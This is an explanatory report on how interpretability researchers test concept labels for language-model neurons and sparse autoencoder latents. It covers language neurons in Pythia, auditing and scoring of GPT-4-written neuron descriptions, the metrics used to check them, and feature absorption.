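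The neurons were highly selective. For example, one neuron in Pythia 1B fires on the word "return" in Go but not in the other programming languages tested, although many of them use the same keyword. This suggests that one of its roles is to distinguish between uses of an ambiguous token.

Whether the exceptions count as errors depends on the neuron's label. In non-French text, the French neuron also fires on French names and other tokens strongly associated with France. Many of the code neurons stop firing inside comments. If comments make up 20% of the tokens in Go files, a neuron that fires on all the rest has a recall of 0.80 for "token in a Go file" and 1 for "Go code". Comments are mostly English, so the second label seems more natural, but the dataset's labels apply to whole files.

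The kind of text also matters for the French neuron. A ninth of the European Parliament data is in French, so French names in speeches in other languages would hardly lower the neuron's precision. In an English newspaper, French names may well be more common than French sentences, so the neuron could fire mostly on names. A better label might be "French or associated with France", which is less tidy but not hard to understand.

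Some evidence suggests that models can represent a language separately from the culture associated with it. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) set neurons linked to particular cultures to zero and measured the change in perplexity, a score that rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Neurons linked to a culture but not to a language accounted for about 76% of the effect of removing all the culture neurons. So a model doesn't have to combine language and culture the way the French neuron does. The paper tested sets of neurons, though, so the result doesn't show how cleanly any single neuron separates the two.

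A context neuron can also respond to more than one language. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) shows 30 context neurons from GPT-2 models, and many of them always fire on text that isn't in English. If a researcher's data contained only French and English, such a neuron would look like a perfect French neuron. Gurnee and colleagues' data had nine European languages, which rules out this mistake for their French neuron.

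### What ablation adds

Ablation means fixing a neuron's activation, usually at zero, to see how the model's output changes. Gurnee and colleagues ablated their context neurons and measured the model's loss, which is higher when the model predicts text less well. In Pythia 70M, ablating one neuron raised the loss on French text by 8% on average. In Pythia 6.9B, ablating one context neuron raised it by only 0.2%. The loss on other kinds of text stayed almost the same.

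The larger model has about 43 times as many neurons, so a single one matters less, perhaps because others carry similar information. However, the two figures may be for different kinds of context, so it would be risky to read a precise trend into them. The paper's examples of language neurons come from the 70M model, while its examples from the 6.9B model identify sources of text, such as patents.

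Ablating a context neuron shows that the model uses it, which reading examples cannot show, but it is a weaker test of whether the neuron's label is correct. Removing a neuron for "French or associated with France" would damage predictions on French text just as much as removing one for French alone. Distinguishing the two labels would also require measuring the damage on English text about France.

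*Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models* (2023) examined how a similar neuron for German affects a Pythia model's predictions. The neuron directly makes common German tokens more likely and has almost no direct effect on common English ones. It also affects predictions indirectly, because later parts of the model use it to complete certain phrases in German text. Early in training, though, the model learned to predict a set of three-token German phrases without relying on the neuron. A neuron's role in the model can therefore change even when the label for what makes it fire stays the same.

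By contrast, as mentioned earlier, ablating single neurons for people's gender, occupation or being alive had little effect.

### Language neurons in larger models

Researchers have since looked for language neurons in larger multilingual models. Many use language activation probability entropy (LAPE), a score that Tang and others introduced in 2024. As *Language Arithmetics* (2025) explains, the method first measures how often each neuron is active in each language, then checks whether one or two languages account for most of that activity. If $r_k$ is the share of tokens in language $k$ on which the neuron's activation is above zero, the score is

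$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_k \tilde r_k \log \tilde r_k, \qquad \tilde r_k = \frac{r_k}{\sum_j r_j}.$$

With a threshold of zero, $r_{\text{French}}$ is the neuron's recall for French, and $\tilde r_{\text{French}}$ is its precision on text with equal amounts of every language. A neuron that is active on 60% of French tokens and 1% of tokens in each of six other languages has a recall of 0.60 and a precision of 0.91. Its LAPE is 0.47, compared with 1.95 for a neuron that is equally active in all seven languages.

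A neuron can have a low LAPE and still have low recall, so the method also filters out neurons that are rarely active. Selecting for recall alone lets in neurons with low precision. *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) took neurons that stayed active throughout every sentence of a language and got a large set, many of them shared between languages.

LAPE's threshold of zero is a limitation too. Suppose a neuron's activation is between 2 and 4 on French and between 0.1 and 1 on everything else. It is always above zero, so LAPE treats it as completely unspecific, though a threshold of 1.5 would separate French perfectly. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) avoids this by comparing the whole range of activations in each language. It selects neurons whose activations on one language, or a small group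 of languages, barely overlap with their activations on the rest.

The study tested the neurons it had selected in Llama 3.1 8B by replacing their activations with the average from other languages. Doing this to the English neurons raised the loss on English Wikipedia text by 1.47, which cut the typical probability of the correct next token by more than three quarters. Replacing the activations of the English neurons chosen by LAPE and a related method had no measurable effect. This is a good reason to be careful with negative results, since a search can miss a neuron for a concept just because its definition of "active" is too crude.

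Chinese was an exception, because replacing the neurons that stood out for Chinese alone raised the loss on Chinese by only 0.01. About 93% of the neurons associated with Chinese were shared with other languages, and most of the total were shared only with Japanese. Replacing those 232 neurons raised the loss by 1.24 on Chinese and 0.92 on Japanese. The study attributes this to the characters that the two writing systems share.

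If that is right, the best label for many of these neurons might be a script rather than a language. Token averages could test this, because Japanese also uses two sets of phonetic characters that Chinese doesn't have. A neuron for the two languages should respond to those characters, but a neuron for the shared characters should not. The method also names a neuron after the smaller group of languages, so some "Chinese and Japanese" neurons may have unusually *low* activation on those languages.

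*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) found a similar difficulty when it applied LAPE to 11 programming languages. For some, turning off the selected neurons hurt performance on the intended language no more than on others. The method worked especially poorly for C# and Java, which closely resemble several other languages. The Go neuron in Pythia may therefore be more specific to its language than most.

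### Is "sport" what the model computes?

The athlete neurons came from a search for neurons that matched a label. *Fact Finding* (2023), a series of posts by a team at Google DeepMind, studied the same kind of fact but started from a model's correct answers and traced how the model produced them. The model was Pythia 2.8B, and the prompts had the form "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The team used 1,500 athletes from baseball, basketball and American football, all of whom the model could already match to the right sport.

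The athlete's sport was present at the last token of the name, well before the model had to answer. Google DeepMind read it out with a linear formula made from the model's weights, including those that produce the words "baseball", "basketball" and "football". The formula gave the right sport for about 90% of the athletes by layer 6 and 98% in layer 16. It worked almost as well when the model saw only the name.

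This makes it less likely that Gurnee and colleagues' neurons were only responding to the topic of the surrounding passage, since a closely related model can identify an athlete's sport from the name alone. But it doesn't show whether the feature represents "plays baseball" or just "baseball". The formula measures how strongly the model's state favours the word "baseball", and a general baseball feature would favour that word too. All the names in this study belonged to athletes, so it has the same gap as the athlete data.

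Most of the computation that maps a name to a sport was spread across five MLP layers, and the team couldn't explain in detail how those layers did it. One neuron stood out for being more active on baseball players than on other athletes, with an AUROC of 0.893. Fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which corresponds to a drop in the typical probability of the right answer from about 85% to 75%. Fixing it at zero lowered that probability to about 57%.

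That effect is much clearer than the one Gurnee and colleagues got from their gender and occupation neurons. This may be partly because they measured how well the model classified people, and a classification changes only if the wrong answer overtakes the right one. Google DeepMind notes that loss is more sensitive, because it changes when the probability of the right answer drops from 85% to 75%, even if the model's answer stays the same.

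On ordinary text, the baseball neuron was broader than its performance on names suggested. In news articles it fired in contexts related to baseball and sometimes to other sports, such as cricket. On Wikipedia it also fired on "External" in the heading "External Links", and on "goal" in "football goalkeeping". The team thought it was probably not monosemantic, though they didn't investigate this closely. One reader suggested that "goal" might fit, because the neuron also makes "football" a less likely answer and American football, unlike soccer, doesn't have goals in this sense. The suggestion is ingenious, but it also shows how easily people can find a theme once they know what they are looking for.

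Another experiment tested whether a player's name simply activates a general topic. If it did, the neurons that matter for "basketball" should also matter for "NBA" and "Chicago Bulls". The team took nine facts about Michael Jordan, including these three, and ablated neurons one at a time on the token "Jordan". Mostly different neurons mattered for each fact. Only two facts, both years, had even moderately similar patterns. This is evidence that the model looks up the sport as a separate fact, though it comes from a single athlete, and other neurons may partly compensate when one is removed.

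The two findings are compatible. A model could look up "baseball" separately from a player's team or league, and still use the same neuron when the word "inning", rather than a player's name, suggests baseball. "Baseball" would then be a better name for the neuron than "baseball player", but it would leave cricket and "External Links" unexplained.

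## Testing a written description of a neuron

The tests so far start from a concept and look for a neuron that matches it. Researchers can also start from a neuron and describe what it responds to. Large models have too many neurons for people to read examples for each one, so researchers often have a second language model write the descriptions. Researchers can test a description such as "days of the week" with precision and recall, like any other label. But the second model wrote this label to fit the neuron, so a low score may only mean that it described the neuron badly.

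### Explain, simulate, score

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The method has three steps, which Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, set out:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that activate the neuron strongly, along with the neuron's activations, and writes a short description of what makes it fire.
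2. A simulator, which is also GPT-4, reads the description and some test passages without the activations. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The researchers compare the predictions with the real activations.

If $s_t$ is the simulated activation on token $t$ and $a_t$ is the real one, the score is the correlation between them:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)(a_t - \bar a)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar s)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar a)^2}}.$$

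The correlation depends on the pattern of the activations, not their scale. If the description is "days of the week" and the text is "See you on Friday", the simulator might predict activations of 0, 0, 0 and 10 for the four words. If the neuron's actual activations are 0.1, 0, 0.2 and 3.1, the correlation is almost 1.

The score depends on the test passages. Most neurons fire so rarely that a few random passages might contain no firings. Bills and colleagues therefore also used "top-and-random" scoring, which combines random passages with those that activate the neuron most strongly.

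They had a second score that measures what the neuron does to the model's output. They ran GPT-2 XL with the simulated activations in place of the real ones and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{simulated}}}{D_{\text{average}}}.$$

$D_{\text{simulated}}$ is the size of that change, and $D_{\text{average}}$ is the size of the change when the neuron's overall average replaces its real activations. A score of 1 means the simulated activations work as well as the real ones, and a score of 0 means they work no better than the average. This test takes a lot of computation, so the team mostly used the correlation, which it found to be a reasonable substitute.

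### The scores on GPT-2 XL

OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, reported results for all 307,200 neurons. The vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. More than 1,000 neurons, well under 1% of the total, had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were "not very interesting". Atkinson and Feucht report that the average score in layer 10 was 0.147 and that scores generally fell in later layers. Scores also fell sharply when GPT-4 described neurons in larger models.

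Bills and colleagues at OpenAI found that some descriptions were too broad. A model can easily make this mistake when it is shown mainly text on which the neuron fires. For example, passages full of Mondays and Fridays fit both "days of the week" and "words about time". Only a passage about something like October or noon would show which is right. The team raised the scores by having GPT-4 come up with possible counterexamples, then revise its description based on how the neuron responded to them.

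### An audit of the best descriptions

Huang and colleagues tested whether a high score meant a description was accurate. They randomly selected 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons whose descriptions scored at least 0.8 and built two sets of test sentences for each.

The researchers tested whether the neuron fires on everything its description covers by having GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit the description and write a sentence around each one. To test whether it fires on anything else, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activate the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fits the description. They then checked the sentences by hand and found that more than 95% were valid. Most of the mistakes involved spelling, because GPT-3.5 has no direct access to the letters in a token. The researchers used a simple program to check descriptions based on spelling, and removed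 sentences that were wrong or ambiguous.

The paper reports a precision of 0.64, a recall of 0.50 and an F1 of 0.56. It defines precision and recall the other way round from this report, so in our terms recall was 0.64 and precision was 0.50. The neurons did not fire on about a third of what their descriptions cover, and half of their firings were on something else. When the researchers paired descriptions with random neurons, F1 was 0, so the descriptions did carry information. But among these 300 neurons, the original score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so it did not show which descriptions were better.

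The recall figure fits the observation that some descriptions were too broad. The low precision means that the descriptions also left out much of what makes the neurons fire. The precision figure is less certain than the recall figure. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing, while GPT-4 wrote the descriptions from strong activations, so a higher threshold might have given a higher precision. The test sentences were also a mix of invented and selected examples, and precision on ordinary text could be quite different.

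The errors show how some descriptions went wrong. One neuron described as "days of the week" also fired on "Google" and "Facebook" when they came after "on", and it missed days that didn't come after "on". It seems to respond partly to a grammatical pattern that "on Wednesday" and "on Facebook" share. Another neuron was described as "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". The researchers wrote pairs of sentences that differed in one word, such as "a minor turning point" and "a major turning point", and the neuron responded about equally to both. "The size of a change" might have been a better description. The researchers read 100 descriptions with errors of this kind and found at least six where the neuron fired on the opposite of what was described.

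More often, the unexpected firings had no clear connection to the description but had something in common with one another. This suggests that many of the neurons were polysemantic and that GPT-4 had described only one of the things each responds to.

### How a half-wrong description gets a perfect score

Huang and colleagues explain why such flawed descriptions could score so well. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If the test has equal numbers of both years, the neuron's precision is 1 but its recall is only 0.50.

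The score comes from ten passages, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. The first five all contain "2000", and the simulator correctly predicts a high activation there. The mistake can lower the score only if "2001" appears in one of the passages. If a share $q$ of all passages contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random passages does is

$$1 - (1 - q)^5 \approx 5q.$$

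If "2001" appears in one passage in a thousand, that chance is about 0.5%. The other 99.5% of the time, the description can get a perfect score. Using 50 random passages would raise the chance only to about 5%. Writing sentences that contain "2001", as the audit did, is far more efficient.

The same weakness affects descriptions that leave something out. If the neuron also fired weakly on "pizza", the test would probably miss it, because the five strongest passages would all contain "2000" and the five random ones would be unlikely to contain "pizza".

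### Swapping a neuron's value

Even an accurate description of what makes a neuron fire might not describe anything the model uses. Huang and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions, which give a neuron the activation it had on a different prompt.

For example, the model should complete "The year after 2000 is" with "2001", and "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". Researchers run the second prompt but set the neuron to its activation from the first. If this neuron alone determines which year the model uses, the answer should change to "2001".

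The team applied the test to groups of neurons with similar descriptions. It chose six broad concepts: numbers, verbs, locations, people's names, expressions of time and plurals. Together, these covered about 80,000 descriptions, 27% of the total. The team tested each concept with two tasks that GPT-2 XL could already do, such as naming the capital of a country or putting a verb into the past tense. For each task, it made 256 pairs of prompts and measured how often the swap produced the expected answer.

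The researchers chose which neurons to swap in three ways: at random, by the score of their descriptions, or by how selectively they fired on the relevant words. Choosing by description score worked about as well as choosing at random on most tasks. It worked better for numbers, but still much worse than choosing by selectivity. In the first layer, swapping the 20% of neurons that fired most selectively had 80% of the effect of swapping the whole layer.

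Swapping a single neuron did not change the model's answer in the expected way on any task. That alone is weak evidence against the descriptions, because the rest of the model still represents the original year and can easily override one neuron's effect. The test also counts only complete changes of answer. A measure of loss, like the one that detected the baseball neuron's effect, could have revealed smaller changes.

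The comparison between ways of choosing neurons is stronger evidence. Some groups of neurons in the same layers did change the answers, and the descriptions were little help in finding them. Choosing neurons by activation had an advantage, though, because the team measured selectivity on the same prompts it used for the test.

### Two checks on the metrics

The audit found one flawed score, and Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 metrics to see which ones reliably detect a bad description. They started with labels that match a unit well, then damaged them in two ways. One check removes half of the true labels at random, to imitate a description that is too narrow. The other adds as many false labels as there are true ones, to imitate a description that is too broad. A reliable metric should fall in both cases.

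The formulas for precision and recall show why neither is enough on its own. Suppose the neuron fires on exactly the tokens in the concept, so that $F = C$. Removing half of the labels leaves a smaller set $C^-$, and

$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap C^-|}{|F|} = \frac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap C^-|}{|C^-|} = 1.$$

Recall doesn't notice the damage, because the neuron still fires on everything that has kept its label. Adding false labels gives a set $C^+$ twice as large as $C$, and

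$$\text{precision} = \frac{|F \cap C^+|}{|F|} = 1, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{|F \cap C^+|}{|C^+|} = \frac{1}{2}.$$

Now precision doesn't notice. F1 and IoU fall both times because their denominators include both sets. For F1,

$$F_1(C^-) = \frac{2 \times \tfrac{1}{2}|C|}{|C| + \tfrac{1}{2}|C|} = \frac{2}{3}, \qquad F_1(C^+) = \frac{2|C|}{|C| + 2|C|} = \frac{2}{3}.$$

The table adds accuracy and the mean difference for a concept that covers 0.1% of tokens and a neuron whose activation is always 1 on the concept and 0 on everything else.

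| Metric | Correct labels | Half the labels removed | Equal number of false labels added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Recall | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| IoU | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Accuracy | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.999 |
| Mean difference | 1 | 0.9995 | 0.50 |

The researchers then ran both checks on real units from image and language models, in eight settings, and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly, for concepts present in anywhere from half of the inputs to one in 10,000. To pass, a metric's score had to drop noticeably in both checks more than 90% of the time, for the real units (averaged over the settings) and for the simulated neurons at every frequency. Only five of the 18 metrics passed: F1, IoU, AUPRC, ordinary correlation and cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers. However, adding 1 to every activation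 made cosine similarity almost useless for matching units to their descriptions, even though it doesn't change what a unit distinguishes.

Correlation passed only when the researchers calculated it on an ordinary sample of inputs. Top-and-random sampling here used 25 of the most activating inputs and 25 random ones. On these samples, adding false labels lowered the correlation for only 60% of units on average, and for 51% in GPT-2 XL, about the same as a coin toss. If the false labels cover one input in a thousand, there is only about a 2.5% chance that any of the 25 random inputs has one. This is the same problem as with "2001", and it affects the score that Bills and colleagues used to pick their best descriptions.

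The errors in real descriptions don't come from losing or gaining labels at random. To check whether this matters, the researchers repeated the tests on an image model, using broader and narrower categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings. The same metrics did well.

F1 passes on average, but it can fail for many individual units. In one image model, removing half the labels lowered F1 for only 57% of units, while correlation, which needs no threshold, fell for 99% of them. F1 may not fall when the threshold is so high that a unit fires on far fewer inputs than the label covers. The size of $C$ then dominates the denominator of F1, so F1 behaves almost like recall.

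### How the metrics ranked on GPT-2

Passing both checks shows only that a metric detects obvious damage. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested whether each metric could match units to descriptions when the correct match was known. In GPT-2, they used the output units for the 500 most common tokens. Each unit gives the probability that one particular token comes next, so its correct description is that token. The test measured how consistently a metric scored correct pairs above incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

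| Metric, in the convention used here | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.9918 | 0.9986 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.9912 | 0.9985 |
| AUPRC | 0.9880 | 0.9951 |
| Precision | 0.9754 | 0.9951 |
| Recall | 0.9655 | 0.9780 |
| F1 and IoU | 0.9569 | 0.9875 |
| Correlation with top-and-random sampling | 0.6705 | 0.7695 |

Correlation ranked first in both models. F1 and IoU ranked ninth in the small model and seventh in the large one. Precision did better than F1 in both models, despite failing one of the checks.

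This is probably because each description is a single token. None is a broader version of another, so a metric that can't detect overly broad descriptions isn't at a disadvantage. The paper also notes that F1 discards information by reducing each activation to "fires" or "doesn't fire". These output units aren't MLP neurons, and the researchers warn that hidden neurons may differ systematically.

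It makes sense to compare candidate descriptions of a neuron by correlation on an ordinary sample, then report precision and recall for the best one, because a correlation of 0.6, for example, doesn't show whether the description is too broad or too narrow.

### Newer ways to write and test descriptions

Cheaper methods let researchers describe far more units. EleutherAI estimated that describing 1.5 million sparse autoencoder features in GPT-2 would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. It also found that language models' descriptions were similar to people's, whereas OpenAI had found GPT-4's descriptions to be worse than people's.

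Another change is to let the describing model run experiments. MAIA, a system for image models that Atkinson and Feucht discuss, can examine the images that activate a unit, create or edit images to test an idea, and revise the idea based on the result. This lets it detect when a description is too broad, which is difficult with a fixed set of strongly activating examples. PRISM, the clustering method described earlier, writes several descriptions for each neuron, which suits polysemantic neurons better.

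The usual test for MAIA is worse than earlier ones, however. Another model generates images that fit the description and some that don't, and the researchers compare the unit's average activation on the two groups. SASC, a 2023 method for text, does something similar with generated passages. Both tests are close to the mean difference, which barely falls when a description is too narrow. For example, a unit that fires on the name of any day of the week would score about as well with the description "Tuesday" as with "days of the week", because it fires on every mention of Tuesday in the generated passages and hardly any of the unrelated text mentions a day.

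Oikarinen and colleagues consider invented text useful for measuring recall when it is paired with a sample of the neuron's real firings to measure precision. The audit of GPT-2 XL worked this way.

These methods describe the input a neuron responds to, but neurons that respond to the same input could affect the output quite differently. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that fires on full stops, which might make a capital letter more likely or help the model count sentences. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2025) introduces five ways to score descriptions that take less compute. One of them changes a unit's activation and scores a description of the effect. This explained some units that tests based on input couldn't.

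Human judgement is still expensive. A person who labels a random sample of text for a rare concept will find almost no examples of it, so most studies have shown people only a unit's strongest activations, which measures precision alone. Oikarinen (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, budgeted about $2.20 for each pair of a neuron and a description, enough for three people to rate each of 180 inputs, with an expected error of 20% to 25% in the estimated correlation. At that price, researchers can tell a good description from a bad one, but probably can't choose between two similar ones.

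### Neuron, describer or English?

A poor score could mean that the neuron has no simple description, that the model writing the description failed to find a simple one, or that the description is too vague to test. Each of these explains some of the poor scores on GPT-2 XL.

There is good evidence that the neurons were part of the problem. Atkinson and Feucht describe an experiment in which Bills and colleagues searched layer 10 for directions (weighted combinations of neurons) that GPT-4 could describe well. These directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's individual neurons. The describer and the scoring method were the same, so GPT-4 could clearly get high scores with more suitable units. However, the search looked for directions with high scores, and it used top-and-random scoring, which can miss serious mistakes, so the gap in accuracy may be smaller than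 the gap in scores.

Combining neurons didn't show that the descriptions themselves were accurate. Huang and colleagues trained probes on groups of neurons with similar descriptions and compared them with probes on random neurons from the same layer.

| Neurons in the probe | F1 with similar descriptions | F1 with random neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| 2 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
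| 16 | 0.73 | 0.69 |

With 16 neurons, choosing by description was hardly better than choosing at random. The concepts were present in the layer, but the descriptions were little help in locating them beyond the first few neurons.

The description "small or minor changes" was also poor, because the neuron responds to large changes too, and a better description was available in plain English. Larger models wrote better descriptions, and revising them helped, so some of the low scores reflect the limits of GPT-4 in 2023. The simulator also predicted activations less well than people did, so it could give a good description a bad score.

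Vague language makes some descriptions impossible to score fairly. Over 30% of the descriptions for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to", as in "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. Some name a broad category and then a narrower one, such as "references to geographical locations, particularly related to Shanghai". Suppose a text has 1,000 place names, ten of which are "Shanghai", and the neuron fires only on those ten. The description's F1 is 1 if it means Shanghai, but about 0.02 if it means all places, because recall is then 0.01.

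Vagueness probably explains little of the 0.56 in the audit, because the researchers removed ambiguous sentences before testing. Vagueness matters more to someone who has to rely on a description and can't ask what it means. Huang and colleagues suggest that descriptions might be better written in a programming language. That would work well for "four-digit numbers that start with 19", but it is hard to see how a short program could define "sarcasm" without using another language model.

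Researchers can often tell why a description failed by reading the errors and rewriting it. If the new version does well on fresh text, the describer wrote a poor description the first time. If two people given the same description label the same tokens differently, the wording is too vague. If they agree on the labels but no short description fits most of the firings, the neuron probably doesn't match any single concept that people have a name for.

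## Whether sparse autoencoder latents fit human concepts better than neurons

When no concept fits a neuron, the neuron may be the wrong unit to name, as the superposition hypothesis suggests. To find better units, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder (SAE), to represent a model's activations with a few active units from a large dictionary. These units are called latents. Researchers name latents after concepts, as they do with neurons, so precision and recall can test those names too.

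### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE takes a vector $x$ from one place in the model, such as the residual stream after a certain layer. An encoder turns $x$ into a list of latent activations $z$, and a decoder tries to rebuild $x$ from that list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, x + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat x = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec}.$$

Each latent therefore has two vectors, which can point in different directions. The encoder vector determines when the latent fires, much as a neuron's input weights do. The decoder vector is what the latent adds to the reconstruction when it fires.

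In the standard design, which Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, set out before comparing it with newer ones, training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1.$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds up all the latents' activations, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The penalty pushes most activations to zero, so only a few latents fire on each token. Some newer designs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest latents. The dictionary has many more latents than the vector it describes has dimensions. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for the Gemma 2 models, includes dictionaries of about 16,000 to a million latents, of which perhaps 20 to 200 fire on a typical token.

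There was good reason to expect SAE latents to match concepts more cleanly than neurons do. If superposition is right, $x$ is the sum of a few feature directions out of a great many, and an SAE is trained to find that kind of description. It can assign a latent to any direction, even one that doesn't line up with a neuron. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, confirmed that this works in a simple case. They trained an SAE with four latents on artificial data made from four features, each with its own direction in a 50-dimensional space. When the features occurred independently, each latent matched one feature perfectly.

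But the training objective rewards only accurate reconstruction and sparsity, and neither is the same as matching a concept. Karvonen and colleagues point out that an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct everything perfectly with just one active at a time. It would need a separate latent for every possible vector, so the latents would not explain anything.

### Testing latents on first letters

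Chanin and colleagues tested how well latents match a simple concept, the first letter of a word. A program can label every token correctly for this concept, so vague or overly strict labels can't explain a poor score.

For each letter, they trained an ordinary linear probe on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, then looked for the latent whose encoder vector was most similar to the probe's direction. This usually left one clear candidate, or at most a few. Choosing latents with a 1-sparse probe gave similar results.

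The F1 scores varied widely from one SAE to another, and none matched the probes. In SAEs with few active latents per token, the letter latents tended to have high precision and low recall, while in those with many active latents they tended towards low precision and high recall. The probes had an advantage over the latents because they were trained on the labels and could use the whole vector, but their scores do show that the vector contained information about first letters.

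One of the better latents was number 6510, from an SAE with about 16,000 latents at layer 3. It fires on most tokens that begin with S, and its F1 for "starts with S" was 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the probe classifies that token correctly and the model can name its first letter. Latent 1085 fires instead, and it responds to variants of that one word, such as "short" and "SHORT". Someone who read only the text that activates latent 6510 wouldn't see this miss and would have little reason to doubt the name "starts with S".

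The researchers checked whether latent 1085 was carrying the missing information in three ways:

- They compared directions. Latent 1085's decoder vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the S probe, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But on "short" it is about five times as active as latent 6510 is when that one fires, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction to the reconstruction.
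- They set each latent to zero while the model named the first letter of "short". Removing latent 1085 reduced the model's preference for "S" far more than removing any other latent did.
- They removed only the "starts with S" part of latent 1085's vector and repeated the ablation. The latent no longer had a significant effect, so its effect had come from that part and not from the rest of what it represents about the word.

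Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption because the specific latent takes over part of the general latent's function. Here, "short" counts as a false negative for latent 6510.

### Why sparsity rewards absorption

Absorption can happen when one concept implies another. Every "short" token also starts with S, so an SAE with a separate latent for each concept would use two on that token. The SAE can lower its sparsity penalty by using only one.

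Chanin and colleagues prove this for a simplified SAE without bias terms. Let $f_1$ be the direction for "starts with S" and $f_2$ the direction for "short". Both have length 1 and they are at right angles. An ordinary S word gives the vector $f_1$, and "short" gives $f_1 + f_2$. The number $\delta$ sets the amount of absorption, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), and the two latents have these vectors:

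$$\text{encoder: } f_1 - \delta f_2 \text{ and } f_2, \qquad \text{decoder: } f_1 \text{ and } f_2 + \delta f_1.$$

The first latent's encoder now subtracts something when the word is "short", and the second latent's decoder adds the missing piece back.

| Token | "Starts with S" latent | "Short" latent | Reconstruction | Total activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another S word | $1$ | $0$ | $f_1$ | $1$ |
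| "short" | $1 - \delta$ | $1$ | $(1-\delta) f_1 + f_2 + \delta f_1 = f_1 + f_2$ | $2 - \delta$ |
| Any other word | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ | $0$ |

The reconstruction is perfect whatever the value of $\delta$, so the first term of the loss can't discourage absorption. The sparsity penalty actively favours it. If $p_{11}$ is the share of tokens that are "short" and $p_{10}$ the share that are other S words, the average total activation is

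$$p_{11}(2 - \delta) + p_{10},$$

which falls steadily as $\delta$ rises. Suppose that 25% of tokens start with S and 5% are "short", which is far too many for real text but makes the arithmetic easy. The average is 0.30 without absorption and 0.25 with complete absorption.

In this proof, the second latent's decoder vector gets longer as it absorbs more. Many SAEs keep all decoder vectors at length 1, which reduces the benefit of absorption because the latent must fire more strongly to add the same amount. The total activation on "short" becomes $1 - \delta + \sqrt{1 + \delta^2}$. This still falls from 2 to about 1.41 as $\delta$ goes from 0 to 1, so training still favors absorption.

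With complete absorption, the "starts with S" latent fires on 20 of every 25 S words and on nothing else, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.80. We would expect the same scores from a neuron that detects a narrower category, but the occurrences this latent misses are all of a single word that no one would think to exclude. If other common words had absorbing latents of their own, recall would fall further, and the exceptions would look even more arbitrary.

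The same thing happened in the artificial data when Chanin and colleagues made the second of their four features occur only alongside the first. The first feature's latent then stopped firing whenever both features were present. The other two features, which were still independent, each kept a perfect latent of their own.

Absorption can also be partial. In another run, the strength of the general feature varied slightly between examples, and its latent activated at only 0.22 instead of 1.00 when the specific feature was also present. Whether that counts as firing depends on the threshold. Absorption can also occur when the specific feature doesn't always imply the general one. When only 95% of examples with the specific feature also had the general one, the general latent still dropped to 0.67 on examples with both.

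Many human concepts are nested like this. Karvonen and colleagues give the example of a latent that seems to mean "mammal" but might really mean "mammal, except pigs".

### Telling absorption from splitting

Splitting also divides one concept among several latents, but people can usually describe the parts. In one of the SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, one latent fires on words that start with a lowercase "l" and another on words that start with a capital "L". Larger dictionaries split concepts more often, much as larger models may have several narrow neurons where a small model has one broad neuron. The letter could be represented by one latent or two without unexplained exceptions, and which is more useful depends on the purpose.

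Chanin and colleagues detect splitting by adding latents to a k-sparse probe one at a time. If a new latent raises F1 by more than 0.03, they count it as part of the split. Adding the second "L" latent clearly raised F1. An absorbing latent usually wouldn't pass this test, because it fires on so few tokens. If 1,000 tokens in the vocabulary start with S and four of them are forms of "short", adding latent 1085 would raise recall by 0.004. Adding a few latents to the probe can therefore repair a split, but repairing absorption might take a separate latent for every missing word.

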